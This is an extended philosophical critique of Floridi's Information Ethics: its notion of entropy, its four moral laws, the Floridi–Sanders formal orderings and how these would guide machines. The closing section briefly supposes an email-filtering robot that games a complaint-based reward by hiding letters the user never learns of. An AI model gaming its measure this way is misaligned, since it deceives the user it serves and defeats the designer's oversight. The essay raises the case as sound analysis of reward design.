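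Hector's family want his body back so that they can burn it, and a funeral pyre destroys a body far more thoroughly than a chariot does. If the wrong lay in damaging the body's structure, cremation would be worse than dragging. Floridi could reply that a funeral adds something valuable to the infosphere, but a funeral is valuable because of what it means to the mourners and meant to Hector. People do feel some unease about damage itself. *The dignity of the human corpse in forensic medicine* describes autopsies as breaking a taboo for many people, which only the expected benefits can justify. But people could feel that unease because they care about the body for itself or because they care about the person it used to be.

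Achilles' treatment of the corpse could also wrong Hector rather than the corpse. *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* discusses the Feinberg-Pitcher position, on which events after a death can harm the person who was once alive. While Hector was dying, he asked Achilles to accept a ransom for his body. On this view, Achilles wrongs the man who made that request. The same paper treats it as common ground that a corpse cannot be harmed or wronged, but Floridi wants the case to show that it can.

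### Changing one detail at a time

The three stories mix several possible causes of disapproval. The dump story, for example, includes both broken glass and a boy who enjoys breaking it. Changing one detail while keeping the rest fixed helps to show which cause matters.

Suppose a rock rolls down a hill and breaks the same windscreens. Under IE, the rock is not to blame, because it is not a responsible agent, but the damage still counts as a small evil. Agents should also prevent entropy under IE, so a passer-by would have some reason to put up a net. On a virtue account, there is nothing to criticise in the rock's fall or in a passer-by who lets it roll. Most people would probably agree with the virtue account.

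Now suppose the boy breaks the glass to build a sculpture from it. Floridi allows that an action can cause some entropy and still leave the infosphere better off, so the sculpture can be good on balance under IE. But he also says that an increase in entropy is "never morally justified", which leaves breaking the glass morally doubtful. On a virtue account, the boy is just making something. The two accounts differ more clearly if he smashes the glass for fun and a stranger makes the same sculpture from it a year later. The dump ends up in the same state, but hardly anyone would give the boy credit. Under IE, the first case could count as one action and the second as two, but they differ in the boy's intention.

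Finally, suppose the boy wrongly believes that the cars are in use and that their owners will come back to find them wrecked. Floridi says an action can be wrong whatever its motives, because of its effect on its patient and on the infosphere. The glass breaks in the same way, so that effect is unchanged and IE gives no additional reason to object. On a virtue account the boy is now much worse, because he is willing to hurt people for fun, and common judgement surely agrees. Floridi could appeal again to lack of care, but the boy's new fault is a lack of care for the owners, not for the glass.

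The virtue account seems to fit ordinary reactions better in all three variations, but these change the agent or his thoughts and keep the object the same. Many people would mind more if the boy were breaking medieval stained glass in a chapel that nobody would ever visit again, even though his attitude might be no different. The object itself seems to matter in this case, and there is some experimental evidence on this.

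### What people condemn in experiments

Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, ran five online studies of how wrong people think it is to destroy things. One resembles Floridi's dump because it removes everybody who might care. The researchers asked 102 participants to imagine that the last man on Earth decides to destroy many things before leaving for another planet. Participants rated how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 items, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (very wrong). The items came in pairs, such as an antique table and a new one, or an original Picasso and a print. Participants gave an average rating of 4.64 to destroying the items that earlier participants had associated with value in their own right, and 3.06 to destroying their more ordinary counterparts.

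This gives Floridi some support. People saw something wrong in the destruction although no one was left to care, and even the ordinary items scored well above 1. But the lists included living things, such as a forest and a sea turtle. The man also destroys everything on purpose, so a participant who disliked his attitude would give high ratings whether or not the objects had any worth. The study did not include a case in which an earthquake destroyed the same things, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

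A theory based on information as such also does not easily explain why destroying some objects seems worse than destroying others. In another study, 108 participants rated 60 things. In the average ratings, the wrongness of destroying a thing rose with its beauty (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match), sacredness (0.65), age (0.49) and rarity (0.42), but had almost no relation to its usefulness or economic value. An antique table need not contain more structure than a new one. IE can explain why a unique object matters more than a copy, but not, in any obvious way, why beauty or sacredness has an effect.

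The 60 things included an abandoned car, grouped with rubbish, wasteland, a highway and a weed as examples of ugliness. Bastian and colleagues report results for the whole set, not for the car alone, so the study does not show how many people would disapprove of breaking its windscreen. Floridi chose a place with nothing beautiful, old or rare in it, so these results suggest that any disapproval would be weak.

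Some evidence also supports Brey's view that we respect objects for the sake of people. When 98 participants judged how wrong it would be to destroy the more valued items in an ordinary setting, the best predictor of their judgments was whether the loss would matter to others. The items' value in their own right was a weaker predictor.

Psychologists have another explanation for reactions to cases that philosophers describe as harmless. A post on Exploring the Problem Space quotes Gray and Pratt's (2025) discussion of a story about sex between adult siblings, written so that nobody gets hurt. Many participants condemn the siblings anyway, and Gray and Pratt argue that these participants see harm despite the description. Readers of Floridi may likewise imagine that the boy will cut himself or move on to a street of parked cars. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*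 supports this theory but acknowledges competing research in which condemnation comes first, driven by disgust or a sense of impurity, and the perception of harm follows. Either theory could explain the reactions to the cows and to Hector's body without assuming that information has worth.

None of these experiments tests Floridi's own three cases, and he cites no survey for them. His "most people" is therefore an assumption.

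### Two machines that agree about the boy

Suppose a developer builds one machine on IE and another on a virtue account, and tests both by asking about the boy in the dump. Both say he should stop, so the developer cannot tell them apart. In other cases, the IE machine might spend money on protecting scrap cars from falling rocks, or advise Hector's family against the pyre. It would also object no more strongly if the boy believed the cars he was stoning belonged to somebody. To find this out before relying on the machine, the developer would have to vary the boy's beliefs and purposes while keeping the damage the same.

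## Entropy as harm: the definition and the four moral laws

Floridi blames the boy in the dump for increasing entropy. Whether a machine could learn to avoid the same fault depends on what Floridi means by "entropy" and on the four moral laws he bases on it.

### What Floridi means by entropy

In his 1999 paper, Floridi describes entropy as a decay of information that ends in the absence of form, pattern, differentiation or content. His *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* defines it more exactly as any destruction or corruption of informational objects. An object is destroyed when it ceases to exist, as when someone burns the only copy of a diary. It is corrupted when it loses some of its properties and becomes a different, poorer object, as when someone tears out ten of the diary's pages. Floridi also counts a contradiction, such as a round square, as total entropy, because no information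 survives in it.

Floridi says that his concept of entropy is "most emphatically not" the thermodynamic one, and that IE does not ask anyone to fight the second law. Suppose somebody burns two books of the same size and paper, one blank and the other containing the only copy of a poem. Both fires raise thermodynamic entropy by about the same amount, but burning the poem does more harm in Floridi's sense. Siponen (2005) objects in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics* that thinking, producing heat and erasing writing all increase entropy. Floridi's distinction answers this objection for thinking and heat, but not for erasing writing, which does destroy structure.

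Shannon entropy doesn't fit either. The word "stop" has four different letters, each making up a quarter of it, so its entropy, calculated from letter frequencies alone, is log₂ 4, or 2 bits per letter. The word "pots" and the nonsense string "tpso" have the same entropy. Similarly, shuffling all the letters on a page of a novel would destroy the story but leave the single-letter entropy unchanged, because every letter would still be there.

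A finer measure, based on pairs of letters, would give the shuffled page a higher entropy, because shuffling breaks up predictable pairs such as "qu". But if a vandal instead replaced every letter with an "a", the story would be lost just as completely, while the page would become perfectly predictable and its Shannon entropy would fall to zero. So neither a rise nor a fall in Shannon entropy can represent the harm Floridi has in mind.

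Floridi obscures this in a footnote to the 1999 paper, where he writes that the more information a message contains, the lower its randomness "and hence the smaller its entropy". In Shannon's theory, more information means more randomness and higher entropy. The tosses of a two-headed coin, for example, have no randomness and carry no information.

Floridi seems to be thinking of noise, since the same footnote describes entropy as a measure of random errors in transmission. Noise does reduce the information that arrives. Suppose someone reports fair coin tosses over a line that randomly reverses 11% of the results. The source produces 1 bit per toss, but the receiver still has about half a bit of uncertainty after each report, so only about half a bit gets through. This remaining uncertainty is a different quantity from the 1 bit of entropy at the source, and the footnote conflates the two.

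The mistake does not invalidate IE, because Floridi goes on to say that he is concerned with meaning and content. In his replies to critics ten years later, he calls Shannon's measures "simply irrelevant here". He still gives information theory a role in the philosophy of information more generally, which he compares to the role of Newton's physics in football, where physics limits what the players can do but nobody can understand the game from physics alone.

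The metaphysical definition also doesn't tell us which properties an object ought to keep, and we need to know that to tell whether it has been corrupted. An editor who cuts a dull chapter from a novel removes properties and leaves a different book, which fits the definition of corruption, though she and the readers may think the book is much better. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, which applies IE to the health records of people who have died, defines damage as a change that degrades a thing from its original state. But a thing's original state isn't always its best one, and "degrades" already assumes a standard.

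Floridi leaves the nature of each kind of thing to "a plurality of ontologies", meaning separate accounts of what people, plants or databases essentially are. For human beings, he refers to human rights. This is sensible, but it means that we use human rights to determine what harms a person, and "entropy" is only a name for the result. White makes a related complaint in *Infosphere to Ethosphere*, that Floridi accepts several sorts of entropy and then applies one of them to everything, from software to a broken windscreen. White concludes that we cannot "put to work" a commitment to avoid entropy until somebody explains why entropy matters morally.

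### The four laws

Floridi numbers his laws from zero:

0. Agents ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere (the null law).
1. They ought to prevent entropy in the infosphere.
2. They ought to remove entropy from the infosphere.
3. They ought to promote information welfare by increasing the quantity, quality and variety of information.

The later version of law 3, in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, drops the word "quantity". Under it, agents should help informational entities and the whole infosphere to flourish by preserving, cultivating and enriching their properties. This is an improvement because, under the first wording, a machine might partly satisfy the law just by storing more data. Both versions require growth as well as protection, which is part of Floridi's answer to the charge that a world with minimal entropy would stagnate. The table of contents of *The Ethics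 of Information* uses the milder term "ethical principles" instead of "laws".

An agent deserves more blame for breaking a lower-numbered law. A librarian in charge of old maps would be most to blame for burning them, less for leaving the sprinklers broken, still less for not repairing a damp map, and least for never adding to the collection. Many people would accept this order because they think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

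An action earns unconditional praise, by contrast, only if it causes no entropy and satisfies at least one of the other three laws. Floridi adds that none of those three ranks above the others, although he has just introduced the list as one of "increasing moral value". Perhaps he means the ranking to apply only to blame. In that case, the laws give a librarian with one free afternoon and no neglected duties no basis for choosing between checking the sprinklers, restoring a map and cataloguing new maps.

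The ranking also takes no account of amounts. A firefighter who smashes a window to save the map room breaks the null law, while a colleague who stands outside and watches breaks only law 1. By the ranking alone, the colleague is less to blame. Floridi's way out is a balance rule. He accepts that most of the actions we call good cause some entropy, and he counts an action as good on balance if

action information − action entropy > 0

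In words, the infosphere must be in a better state after the action than before it. The firefighter passes this test easily.

A subtraction needs amounts in a common unit, and Floridi does not supply one. In 1999 he claimed that if morality needed calculation, IE could draw on information theory and would be "literally orders of magnitude more powerful" than adding up happiness. But in the same passage he doubted that anyone could get from quantities to meaning. The formal ordering he devised with Jeff Sanders ranks states from better to worse but gives no amounts to subtract. It seems best to read the formula as shorthand for an overall judgement. People easily judge that a room full of old maps matters more than a pane of glass, but the formula gives a machine no method for reaching that judgement.

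### Whether later good can cancel an evil

Floridi also says that evil is monotonic. He takes the word from logic, where reasoning is monotonic if adding new premises never overturns an old conclusion. In ethics, it means no later event can make an evil act stop being evil. His example is the torture of an innocent child. A consequentialist has to admit that, in theory, enough resulting happiness could justify the torture. Floridi thinks IE is better because it does not allow this. Goodness, by contrast, is non-monotonic, since a well-meant act can turn out badly.

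He adds that nothing justifies breaking the null law, even when entropy is inevitable. This is hard to reconcile with the balance rule. Suppose a surgeon amputates an infected leg to save a patient's life. The patient is better off on balance, so the operation is good, but it destroys part of a body, so it is also unjustified.

Floridi could count each evil as a permanent loss that a larger gain can outweigh. The lost leg remains a loss, but the saved life is a larger gain, so the surgeon should operate and may still regret what she had to do. This is coherent and fits how many people feel about hard choices. But it would also let a large enough gain outweigh the torture of a child, so IE would permit what Floridi criticises consequentialists for permitting.

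Alternatively, he could treat the null law as absolute. That would rule out the torture, but also the amputation. Siponen objects that it would then always be wrong to kill an insect or erase a piece of writing. He mentions a suggestion that cockroaches had spread SARS in Hong Kong, and finds it odd that anyone should have to let them live. A machine that obeyed an absolute null law could hardly function, because it could not overwrite an old file or clear its own temporary data.

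A third option is to ban the gravest evils absolutely and weigh gains against losses for everything else. Floridi comes close to this when he writes of "utter evil" and says that killing, torture and injustice make minor changes in entropy irrelevant. But the four laws do not say which evils are grave enough to ban. The amount of entropy cannot determine this either, since demolishing an empty cathedral may destroy more structure than torturing a person does. The ban would need another basis, such as human rights.

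In his later replies, Floridi lets good outweigh evil. Answering John Sullins, he says that some moral evil is unavoidable and that the task is to outweigh it with more good. He compares this to football, where a team can concede goals and still win by scoring more, and rejects the view that a team wins only if it concedes nothing. This makes IE much easier to live by. It also answers Siponen's objection about cockroaches, since Floridi says that even a biological virus must sometimes die for the sake of its environment. However, it gives up the advantage over consequentialism that he claimed in 1999, unless he adds a separate ban on acts such as torture.

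Floridi says that because evil is permanent, nobody should gamble on being lucky. This advice holds under every interpretation of his theory. A driver who speeds through a city centre may hurt no one, but only because other drivers and pedestrians are careful, and he has no right to rely on them. A machine built on this or almost any other moral theory could follow the advice by avoiding actions that might do irreversible damage.

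### Twenty-seven properties and their conflicts

An agent that wants to avoid entropy has to recognise it. The nearest thing to a checklist is a table in the 1999 paper of 27 properties that either make the infosphere possible or help it flourish. Beside most of them, Floridi names the corresponding form of entropy. He sorts the properties into four groups:

- Three modal properties concern whether a thing could exist and does exist. They are consistency, implementability and occurrence.
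- Thirteen humanistic properties concern preservation and wholeness, and include safety, confidentiality, accuracy and completeness.
- Seven "illuministic" properties, named after the Enlightenment, concern openness and order, and include availability, dissemination and accessibility.
- Four constructionist properties concern growth and improvement. Three of them are the capacity for correction, updating and upgrading, and the fourth, which he calls normativity, is the removal of useless redundancy.

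Many ordinary actions serve one property at the expense of another.

| Action | Property it serves | Property it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a private letter | Dissemination, whose opposite is secrecy | Confidentiality, whose opposite is disclosure |
| Deleting an old arrest record | Currency, which includes forgetting | Persistency and completeness |
| Keeping a spare copy of an archive | Safety from loss | Normativity, if the copy is useless |
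| Revising a reference work every day | Currency | Stability |

Floridi gives the example of arrest records. He cites a United States statute that, by his account, allows them to stay on file for no more than seven years after a case ends. He does not mention that deleting them makes the file less complete.

Conflicts of this kind don't refute a theory. A doctor who values both honesty and kindness sometimes has to choose between them, and nobody concludes that she should value neither. But she has separate names for the two values and can ask which matters more for a particular patient. Floridi calls both secrecy and disclosure entropy, so an instruction to minimise entropy does not favour either. To choose, an agent would need to know how much each property counts in each situation, but Floridi calls his list tentative and attaches no weights to it.

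### A leaked medical file

Suppose a machine runs a news website and someone sends it a leaked file containing a named woman's medical history. The machine must decide whether to publish it.

If the machine publishes, it adds disclosure, and if it doesn't, it leaves some secrecy in place. The order of the laws can decide between these options. Publishing would violate the null law by causing entropy, while keeping quiet would at most violate law 2 by failing to remove some. The machine should therefore not publish.

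Floridi's theory of privacy supports the same answer. He holds that a person is her information, so anybody who looks at her private information without permission trespasses on her, however harmless the contents. He imagines a husband who secretly reads his wife's diary and finds only memories of their love, but has still done wrong. Floridi adds that accessing information copies it, so something private and unique becomes public and escapes the person's control. IE is at its best here because it gives a clear verdict that most people would share, and that verdict doesn't depend on whether the wife suffers any harm. IE can also cover patients who have died, the subject of *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*.

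Suppose the file also shows that the hospital gave the woman a faulty heart valve and has fitted the same valve in two hundred other patients, who don't know. Law 1 requires the machine to prevent the damage to them. But publishing would still break the null law, which comes first in the order of blame, so the ranking favours silence. The balance rule probably favours publication, since two hundred lives weigh more than one person's privacy. The answer therefore depends on which of Floridi's rules the machine applies first. He accepts that society may tolerate breaches of privacy in special circumstances, such as inspecting a bank account or tapping a telephone, but the four laws do not specify those circumstances.

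A good editor would probably remove the woman's name and publish the rest, or take the file to a regulator. IE can justify this, because the warning gets out with less disclosure. But removing the name also makes the file less complete, and completeness is on the list too. The editor knows that losing a name is trivial and revealing a diagnosis is serious, because she knows what illness and exposure are like for people. A machine that had only the table would have no basis for this judgment. A cruder machine that measured information by bits in storage would publish everything, since each copy would add to the total and leave the original file intact.

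### Whether the laws guide anyone

Several critics doubt that IE tells people what to do. Tony Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, argues that its practical implications are mostly unclear. Siponen's complaint is partly psychological. Ordinary computer users have some idea of happiness and pain, but they can't calculate entropy, and few would be upset to hear that they had increased it. He thinks a hacker is more likely to respond to the question "What if other people treated me that way?"

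This matters less for a machine, which can follow a rule without feeling upset. More importantly for machines, Siponen observes that Floridi and Sanders do not mention entropy when they describe a future thermostat that controls the temperature in a hospital. They call it morally good if it keeps the patients' well-being within agreed limits. Anyone who wanted the thermostat to work would also specify its goal in terms of human welfare.

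In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, the philosopher Rafael Capurro (2008) argues that people cannot follow the laws at all, because they have to delete viruses and junk email, computers produce waste, and nobody can prevent their own death. He cites an estimate that more than 40 billion of the nearly 97 billion emails sent each day in 2007 were spam. He also denies that creating information and losing it are moral opposites, because memory requires forgetting and communication requires selection. Capurro finds it unclear how entropy, a physical phenomenon, connects with the infosphere.

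Floridi replied that Capurro had missed a point Floridi had repeated since 1999. Entropy in IE is a metaphysical term for "Non-Being or Nothingness", distinct from both Shannon's measure and the physicist's, and it increases when something destroys or degrades being. Capurro answered that the word is misleading because of its strong links with science. Floridi is right that his laws do not forbid producing waste heat. But his definition doesn't resolve the spam problem, because a junk email is an informational object and deleting it destroys that object in the metaphysical sense too. The claim that the email's worth is tiny and that other considerations can override it does help, but the agent then needs to know what those considerations are.

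Floridi's general defence of the guidance IE offers is that IE was never a procedure for producing answers. He wrote in 1999 that he had never described it as algorithmic. When John Barker asked how to measure moral worth, Floridi replied that judgements of better and worse require practical wisdom, "not a pocket calculator". He still thinks general principles are useful. His example is environmental ethics, which starts from the value of life and the absence of suffering, and he thinks these principles help a great deal with real problems. Floridi says he and others have applied IE to subjects including privacy, cheating in games and the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to information technology.

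This is a reasonable defence of a theory for people. Kant's ethics doesn't produce answers mechanically either, and few philosophers reject it for that reason. The comparison with environmental ethics is weaker. A vet can recognise a suffering animal without having read any environmental ethics, and so can tell when the principle applies. But to recognise metaphysical entropy, an agent must already know what counts as a degraded state for the thing it is judging, which is what it wanted guidance on.

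Floridi's more practical advice also favours both restraint and action. In 1999 he wrote that our first duty is to understand before we act, and that moral education consists mainly in learning not to interfere with the world, because we seldom know where even a well-meant action will lead. In the same paper he wrote that IE prizes building and improving things above any other attitude to life. A wise person can combine the two by learning about a river before damming it. A machine, like every agent, would have to act on incomplete knowledge, so it would also need to know how much understanding is enough.

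When IE is used to choose a machine's values, the appeal to practical wisdom takes away the independence from human opinion that made IE attractive. A developer could still use IE, because a machine need not apply rules mechanically. The developer could give a language model the four laws in plain words and rely on its training for the judgement. But the model would have learned that judgement from what people have written and from the answers its trainers preferred, so it would spare the patient's name because people care about privacy.

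The developer would also find it hard to check the result. Suppose two companies train models on the same four laws but with different examples of good judgement. One model publishes the file about the heart valves to prevent entropy, and the other withholds it to avoid causing entropy. The laws can justify either choice, so the companies would have to argue about patients, hospitals and privacy to decide which model was right.

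## The mathematical version: ordering states from better to worse

The four moral laws leave a case like the leaked medical file unsettled because they do not rank the possible outcomes. In *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (1999) proposed a way to write such a ranking mathematically. Sanders is a computer scientist, and the approach comes from formal methods, a branch of computing that uses mathematical descriptions of programs to prove what they will do. Their proposal covers only cyberspace (stored data and the programs that act on it), not the whole infosphere.

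In the mathematical version, somebody first ranks the states a system can be in from better to worse. An action that moves the system to a worse state increases its "entropy" and counts as evil. "Entropy" therefore refers to a place in the ranking. The ranking can concern disorder, but it can equally concern lost emails or broken glass.

### States, orderings and levels

A system's state space, X, is the set of all states it can be in. For a lamp, X has two members, on and off. For a computer network, X includes every possible combination of the computers' contents. An action links each starting state to the state or states that can follow it. Pressing the lamp's switch links "on" to "off" and "off" to "on".

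In the section *Entropy structures*, they rank the states with a pre-order, written ≤. Here x ≤ y means that x has no more entropy than y, so x is at least as good. A pre-order has to satisfy two conditions:

- x ≤ x for every state x.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.

These conditions prevent a ranking from going in a circle, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x, but they allow some pairs of states to have no ranking. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, the two states are equivalent, written x ∼ y. An entropy structure is the state space together with the pre-order and this equivalence, (X, ≤, ∼).

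The simplest way to get a pre-order is to choose a level function, λ, which assigns a number to each state. Then x ≤ y exactly when λ(x) ≤ λ(y), and a higher number means a worse state. A level function makes any two states comparable, and different states can have the same level.

### Messages on a bad line

One of their examples is a sender who transmits data over an imperfect line. The state is two lists, one of the data sent and one of the data received. The level is the number of places where the lists differ.

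Suppose the sender has sent 7, 2, 9, 4 and the receiver has received 7, 2, 5, 4. One message is wrong, so λ = 1. The sender now sends a 6. If it arrives as an 8, λ rises to 2 and the line has increased entropy. If it arrives as a 6, λ stays at 1.

In this example, a line can at best leave the level unchanged, because each new message goes on the end of the lists and the old errors stay where they are. The count also gives every error the same weight. If the numbers were doses of a drug, changing 5 milligrams to 6 would add as much entropy as changing 5 to 500.

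In a variation, the line loses messages instead of corrupting them, and the level is the number lost. If the sender repeats a lost message and it arrives, the record still contains one loss, although the receiver now has every message. This fits Floridi's view that later good never cancels an evil, but it's an odd measure for anyone who mainly wants the receiver to end up informed.

*Webbot*, another of the paper's examples, deals with a robot that filters a user's email. The state consists of the incoming messages and those the robot passes on. For each message d, the condition pass(d) is true if the user ought to receive it. The level, λ, is the number of messages the robot handles wrongly, either by blocking one it should pass or by passing one it should block. Suppose ten messages come in and the user ought to receive six of them. If the robot passes five of the six along with one advertisement,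 it has made two errors, so λ = 2.

*Webbot* also contains an ordering that doesn't use numbers, in which one state is at least as good as another only if all its errors also occur in the other. Suppose one robot blocks a letter from the user's bank, while another blocks a letter from her sister and lets an advertisement through. Counting errors ranks the first robot higher, with one error against two. The other ordering ranks neither higher, because the robots made different errors. Counting can rank any two states because it treats every error as equally bad. Without that assumption, many pairs of states can't be ranked.

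### Good, evil and benign actions

The section *Entropy-changing actions* contains the moral definitions. Here, x is the state before an action and x′ is a state that can follow it.

- An action is good if x′ ≤ x for every possible x and x′.
- It is evil if x ≤ x′ for at least one possible x and x′.
- It is benign if x ∼ x′ for every possible x and x′.

An action is good only if it passes in every case, and a single failure makes it evil. Floridi and Sanders intended this asymmetry, which reflects how engineers judge software. A program that calculates doses for a radiotherapy machine is faulty if it gives one patient in ten thousand a lethal dose, however well it treats the others. Showing that the program is safe requires a proof that no input leads to such a dose, while one example is enough to show that it is unsafe.

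They also define action B as more evil than action A if, from any given starting state, B leads to a state with higher entropy than A does. In symbols, x′ ≤ x″ whenever A can lead from x to x′ and B can lead from x to x″.

### Why doing nothing comes out evil

The definition of evil mistakenly uses ≤, which allows equality. Doing nothing leaves x unchanged, and x ≤ x, so doing nothing counts as evil. It also meets the conditions for good and benign, so it is all three at once. A perfect telephone line is evil too, since it leaves the number of errors unchanged. This is clearly unintended, because in the paper's own examples a line that corrupts nothing is benign.

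The same slip affects the comparison of actions. Under the formula, any action with a single possible result from each starting state is "more evil" than itself, because no result is better than itself. The formula means something closer to "at least as bad as". It can also apply to two good actions. If one program removes five viruses from every infected computer and another removes only three, the weaker program is "more evil", though both only help.

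Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, restated the definitions in words. In this version, an action is good if it never leads to a state that is greater in the entropy ordering, and evil if it sometimes does. "Greater" excludes equality, so no action can be both good and evil, and doing nothing is good. They do not mention a correction, however, and a footnote refers readers to the 1999 paper for the formal definitions. They also redefine a "benign" action as one that decreases entropy, so doing nothing is now good but not benign.

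A cleaner repair uses a strict order. Let x < y mean that x ≤ y but not y ≤ x, so y is definitely worse. An action is evil if x < x′ in at least one case. It is benign if x ∼ x′ in every case. It is good if x′ ≤ x in every case and x′ < x in at least one, which means it never makes things worse or leaves them unranked, and makes them better at least once.

| Action | Definitions as printed in 1999 | Definitions with a strict order |
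|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Good, evil and benign | Benign |
| Removing a virus if there is one | Good and evil | Good |
| Corrupting every message | Evil | Evil |

The virus remover counts as evil in the 1999 version because it sometimes runs on a clean computer and changes nothing. With a strict order and a level function, every action falls into exactly one of the three classes. If the ordering leaves some states unranked, some actions fit none of the classes. Suppose somebody adjusts the email robot so that it releases the bank's letter but blocks the sister's. The new state is neither better nor worse under the ordering that compares the errors themselves, so the strict definitions don't classify the adjustment. Under the 2001 wording, the adjustment and its reversal are both good, because neither produces a greater state than the one before it.

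The mistake is therefore easy to fix and does little damage to the proposal, but it would matter more in a machine. A program that applied the definitions as printed and refused every evil action would have to refuse any action that might leave things unchanged, including doing nothing. If nothing on the computer needed improving, the program might have no permitted option.

### One bad start is enough

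Under the strict order, one bad case still makes an action evil. Switching on a light is harmless almost everywhere, but in a darkroom it can ruin undeveloped film. If the state space includes that darkroom, switching on a light counts as evil. The definition does not account for how likely or severe the bad case is, or how much good the action does in other cases.

A program that repairs a serious fault on 999,999 kinds of computer but erases one file on a rare millionth kind is evil, and so is a program that erases everything on all of them. The comparison of actions ranks the second program below the first, because it leaves every computer worse off than the first does. But it cannot rank the repair program against doing nothing, because the repair program gives a better result on most computers and a worse one on the rare kind. A machine that simply avoided evil actions would leave all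 the faults unrepaired.

An engineer would avoid this problem by checking for the rare computer before running the repair. The new action, "check and then repair", has no bad starting state, so it counts as good. This is sensible, but the verdict then depends on how somebody describes the action and which starting states they include. They can often list those states exactly for a small program, but a machine that works among people meets situations that nobody has listed, and nearly anything it does could go wrong in some of them.

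In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders give a similar rule for agents instead of single actions. They describe morality as a threshold on the features an observer chooses to watch. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. By that standard, a filter that blocks one important letter is as evil as one that blocks them all, unless the threshold allows for some errors. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) criticises this use of thresholds and concludes that Floridi and Sanders's description of moral agents is "too artificial and too simple" to be a natural account of morality.

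The rule is much more usable if it allows for errors, as the hospital thermostat that Siponen discusses does. The patients, or somebody acting for them, would have to agree on the allowance, and they could not work out from the mathematics whether half a degree is too much.

### Where the ordering comes from

The most important question about entropy structures is how anyone knows which states are worse. In *Entropy-based Information Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders warn that without a prior view of good and bad structure, the notion of entropy is "in danger of becoming circular". In the theory, corrupting a message is evil because it increases entropy, and it increases entropy because the ordering places corrupted messages among the worse states. If they are placed there only because corrupting messages is evil, the theory hasn't explained why it is evil.

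They avoid this problem by letting people supply the view. They write that the contents of cyberspace are objective but our evaluation of them is "naturally subjective". The same person can be a proper recipient of an email in one situation and an eavesdropper in another, though the same bits reach the same screen. The 2001 paper gives a similar example of a program that deletes data, which is bad if the data is useful but good if nobody can reach it any longer. Someone has to know what is useful to tell the two cases apart.

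In that paper, Floridi and Sanders contrast this with thermodynamics, where they think no judgement is needed because any increase in randomness counts as bad. But physics only measures the increase, so calling it bad is a judgement there as well as in cyberspace. For example, an ice cube melting in a drink raises entropy, but the person who put it there is pleased with the result.

The judgement is easy to overlook in some examples because the description of the state already includes it. In *Virus*, the state of a computer is a pair: its actual state and its state as it ought to be. The entropy level is the number of bits that differ between the two. An approved update can change millions of bits without raising the level, because the specification changes too, while a dormant virus raises it at once. This works well if everyone accepts the specification. If an employer's specification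 includes software that secretly records what employees type, an employee who removes that software increases entropy. Floridi and Sanders also concede that one wrong bit in certain places could have unpredictable consequences, so even with an accepted specification, the count is a poor guide to how much harm a virus does.

They go further in *Breaking a windscreen*, where they return to the child who throws stones at a car in a dump and order the states of the windscreen in two ways. One ordering ranks them by the windscreen's worth as an information object, so smashing it increases entropy. The other ranks them by its capacity to become something else, so smashing it helps with recycling and decreases entropy. (As printed, the recycling ordering runs the wrong way for this verdict, since more of a valuable capacity should mean less entropy. Reversing it, as they do with the other ordering,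 seems to fix this.) They call the treatment "absurdly naïve" because it ignores the child's intentions. It is still a striking concession from Floridi, who had used the same story in 1999 as evidence for IE, because whether the story supports IE now depends on which ordering the reader uses.

*Combining entropy structures* provides ways to combine orderings, but these don't settle the disagreement. Under conjunction, one state is at least as good as another only if both orderings rank it so. The two windscreen orderings disagree, so smashing the glass is neither good nor evil. Under lexical combination, one ordering takes priority and the other breaks ties, as the second letter of a word does in a dictionary. This gives a verdict, but somebody has to decide whether the car or the recycling takes priority. The printed formula for lexical combination also has a slip like the one in the definition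 of evil. Its first clause accepts ties, so the tie-breaking ordering never has any effect. Using a strict order in that clause would fix this.

### The censor's level function

The line with the bad connection shows that the verdict depends completely on the ordering. Suppose the messages come from a banned newspaper and a censor wants to keep them from its readers. He can use the same state space, with its two lists, and the same definitions. He changes only the level function, which now counts the messages that reach the readers intact. The line corrupted one of the first four messages, so his level after those four is 3.

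| What happens to the fifth message | Level as the number corrupted | Level as the number that reach readers |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives intact | Stays at 1: benign | Rises from 3 to 4: evil |
| The line corrupts it | Rises from 1 to 2: evil | Stays at 3: benign |

The verdicts are reversed, but the censor has made no mathematical error. His level function gives a proper pre-order, and he can prove his conclusions as rigorously as the newspaper can. Putting a minus sign in front of any level function turns the best states into the worst, and the result is still an entropy structure. The conditions on a pre-order rule out rankings that go in a circle, but they don't rule out a consistent ranking that is wrong.

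A measure of structure that needed no human judgement might break the circle, but an entropy structure does need it, and Floridi and Sanders do not claim otherwise. In their conclusion, they say that people's common-sense values set the ordering and rigorous reasoning then determines how an action affects it.

*Requirements revisited* illustrates this with a lawsuit. The plaintiff and the defendant would first agree on an entropy structure, perhaps with a judge to find a compromise. The plaintiff would then look for an example in which the defendant's action increased entropy, and the defendant would try to prove that there was none. This use of mathematics is attractive because it could separate disagreements about values from disagreements about what a program does. But most of the moral argument would take place before the proof began. If one party were the censor and the other the newspaper,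 they might never agree on an ordering.

The proof could also be difficult. Floridi and Sanders point out that two interacting components with p and q states have pq states between them. Ten components with 100 states each have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Looking only at the level, rather than every detail of the state, can make the task much smaller. But it cannot make every question answerable, because some questions about a program's effects depend on whether the program ever stops, and no general procedure can determine that for all programs.

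### Comparison with a reward function

Someone who builds a learning machine makes much the same choice as someone who defines an entropy structure. A reward function assigns a number to the machine's results, and training pushes the machine towards results with higher numbers. The negative of a level function could serve as a reward function. The email robot, for example, could lose one point for each message it handled wrongly.

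The designer would then need to know which messages the user ought to receive. She might count a message as wrongly handled if the user complains about it, but the robot could then score well by blocking letters that the user never learns about. The designer might also decide that losing a job offer is a hundred times worse than letting in an advertisement. Both decisions concern what matters to the user, and the designer could not derive the figure of one hundred from the formula itself.

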